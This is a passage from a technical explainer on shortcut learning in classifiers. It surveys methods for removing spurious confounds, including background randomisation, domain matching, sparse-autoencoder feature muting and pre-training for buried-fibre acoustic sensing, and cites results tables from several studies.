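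Backgrounds are harder to replace in audio than in photographs, because adding a dry background doesn't remove the hiss from a wet recording. Adding the same kinds of background to both classes is safer than adding hiss only to dry recordings of non-targets. The latter would make hiss equally common in both classes, but the classifier might then distinguish artificial hiss from real hiss.

The new background must also leave the target detectable. When Alavi randomised the backgrounds of bird pictures but left a second confound in place, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% in another run, where 5% of the training pictures showed a bird of the wrong class under the original label. Masking a footstep with loud traffic while keeping the label "person" is less extreme, because it hides the target rather than replacing it, but the network can still learn only the traffic from that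 recording.

Automatic editing can also leave the original background in place. In Alavi's tests, the image generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of its accepted edits switched the background to the other type. This low rate probably explains much of the gap between generated and exact replacements. A team that mixes sensor backgrounds can check for the same problem by training a probe to identify the original condition after mixing.

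Domain generalisation needs to know which site or room each recording came from, but not which feature of the room is misleading. *AirFi* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Wi-Fi gesture recogniser of this kind. It adds random noise to recordings from several rooms, uses a neural network to turn them into features, and trains the network to make the features from different rooms statistically similar. A classifier then learns the gestures from those features. Leaving out AirFi's other components, the objective is roughly

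classification loss + *λ* × (difference between the rooms' feature distributions)

where *λ* controls how strongly the network must match the rooms. AirFi measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average of many functions of the features in each room. It needs no data from the new room, and Wang and colleagues report that it did better there than the systems they compared it with.

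Matching works best if each room has a similar mix of gestures. If people mostly wave in one room and point in the other, making the two rooms' features alike may remove the difference between waving and pointing. Matching also doesn't remove a confound that is identical in every training room, and a grouped split can't reveal such a confound either.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes growing evidence that improvements from GroupDRO, reweighting and related methods do not necessarily hold under real changes in conditions. A team should therefore test the retrained classifier on new recordings rather than rely on a rebalanced version of the old test set.

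### Muting features linked to the confound

A team that cannot retrain the network may be able to suppress part of what it has learned. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, do this between the network's internal features and its last layer. Single units in a network often respond to both the target and the confound, so switching them off directly would damage the classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the features as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the originals. It minimises

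(1/*M*) Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ‖² + *λ* (1/*M*) Σ |*h*ᵢⱼ|

where *M* is the number of pictures, *x*ᵢ the original features, *x̂*ᵢ the reconstruction and *h*ᵢⱼ the numbers in the longer list. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many numbers at once.

The researchers used a set of labelled pictures to calculate how strongly each number in the longer list correlated with the presence of the confound. They set the 1% of numbers with the strongest correlations to zero, reconstructed the features and passed them to the original last layer. They tested this on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which half of the benign lesions but almost none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch beside them. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

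| Dataset and network | Labelled pictures per group | No remedy | Last-layer retraining | Group subsampling | Muting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 25 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.9% |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 200 | 33.5% | 73.0% | 58.1% | 74.8% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 25 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 83.3% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 200 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 25 | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.2% |
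| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 200 | 20.2% | 57.0% | 72.1% | 50.3% |

Muting did best with ResNet50 and few labels. With AlexNet, an older network, it did worse than both alternatives on Waterbirds, perhaps because the autoencoder couldn't separate the background from the bird as cleanly. Each test group had only 100 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

In several cases, 50 labelled pictures from a single class worked nearly as well. On ISIC with ResNet50, the score was 74.3% when all the labelled pictures showed benign lesions. Such labels would be much easier to collect when the target is rare, since a team could record only non-targets on wet and dry ground.

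The labelled set must not contain the same confound. Ahsan and colleagues used equal numbers from each group. In the original wet-ground data, a feature that identified the target perfectly would correlate with wetness at 0.8, so muting the features most correlated with wetness might remove the target signal. Calculating the correlation within one class avoids this problem.

Switching off units without an autoencoder has brought smaller gains. On ISIC, Le and colleagues removed ResNet18 units that responded mainly to the patch, which raised accuracy for malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 56%. Retraining also lowered accuracy for benign lesions without a patch from 92% to 81%, a loss not visible in the average, which stayed at about 84%.

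### When another shortcut remains

All of these methods become less predictable when a dataset has several confounds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem, using the task of distinguishing city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars have a matching background and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. Neither matches in only 0.25% of the pictures, or about ten of the 4,000 in each class.

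After ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on the usual mixture. It was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. The effect of JTT depended on how long its first network was trained. One pass through the data reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but increased the object drop to 13.3. Two passes reduced the object drop to 5.3 points but increased the background drop to 23.3. Accuracy improved in both cases when both cues were unusual, so reporting only the worst group would have hidden the larger drop for one of the cues.

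Alavi later explained how this can happen in a simple linear model, where each cue adds to or subtracts from a score. Suppose a detector reports a target when the score is positive. Footsteps add 2 points, wet ground adds 1 and dry ground subtracts 1, while wind adds 2.5 and calm subtracts 2.5. A person on wet ground in calm weather scores 0.5, and the detector finds them. If engineers remove the influence of wetness, the score becomes −0.5 and the detector misses them, because calm still subtracts 2.5 points and wet ground no longer offsets part of that.

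In the same example, the score for a person on dry ground in calm weather rises from −1.5 to −0.5, so the detector still misses them, but by less. Alavi proved that in this model, randomising another confound can lower accuracy for some groups but never for the worst one. Tests with bird pictures matched this prediction. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% for pictures in which only a watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both confounds raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

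Removing a known confound is therefore still worthwhile, but the team needs to check every group afterwards. Li, Evtimov and colleagues had some success treating both confounds at once. Their method trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and combines these layers according to the alteration it detects. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no confound labels on individual pictures, but someone must know the kinds of confound and how to alter them.

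A December 2024 study of knee X-rays suggests that unknown confounds can be numerous. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. These scores are modest but clearly better than guessing, even though a knee should not reveal either trait. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* lists the X-ray machine's model and location among the cues.

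Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes attempts to remove such cues as only marginally successful. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had previously ignored. This claim is stronger than Alavi's explanation, in which the remaining cue influences the network as much as it did before. Both could be true, since a network retrained without its easiest cue may learn features that were unnecessary before.

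The knee study is an extreme case because its data presumably contained no target signal, so once the researchers removed one confound, any remaining accuracy had to come from others. A detector trained on recordings with clear footsteps can use the footsteps instead, but this is less reassuring when the target is faint. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that tests for known shortcuts do not establish that a model has switched to meaningful features.

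### Pre-training for a buried fibre

Pre-training on other data might help a network learn the target before it learns patterns specific to a small dataset. Duan, Chen and He (2025) used pre-training for distributed acoustic sensing in *A cross-modal pre-training framework with video data for improving performance and generalization*. They turned the signal from each point on the fibre into a spectrogram and stacked the spectrograms into a three-dimensional block, like a video. They started with a network already trained to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos, then trained it to reconstruct fibre blocks with 90% of each block hidden. This second stage used about 12,000 public recordings without their labels.

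Spectrograms may help because they show a vibration's pattern of frequencies. The grip between fibre and soil varies along a cable, which changes the strength of a vibration more than this pattern. A network that uses the pattern may therefore depend less on where the cable lies.

For a field test, Duan and colleagues buried a fibre in a 135-metre trench in Zhengzhou, China, and used about 70 metres of the trench to record road rollers, excavators, forklifts, an electric drill and background noise. Of about 1,400 recordings, they used 80% of each class for training and the rest for testing. After fine-tuning on the training recordings, the pre-trained network misclassified 4.7% of the test recordings, compared with 19.1% for the same network trained from scratch. With only 280 training recordings, the error rates were 9.1% and 34.8%.

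This is good evidence that pre-training reduces the number of labelled recordings needed at a new site, because the pre-training data didn't include these machines or this trench. But the training and test recordings apparently came from the same deployment, and the researchers don't describe separating them by day, run or position. So the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work in another trench, in wet soil or with a different excavator.

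It also leaves open what the network learned faster. If each machine worked in its own session, a pre-trained network might be better at recognising the machine, the session or both. For example, the loaded and unloaded forklift were the same vehicle, and the pre-trained network correctly classified seven of roughly 11 loaded test recordings, while the other network correctly classified only one. The extra weight could explain this, but so could differences between the runs.

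Duan and colleagues could easily check some of this with the existing data. They could train on some runs and test on others, if each class has several runs, or train on the straight part of the trench and test on the curved part. Testing for a confound present throughout the deployment would require new recordings of every machine passing over a second trench in both wet and dry weather.
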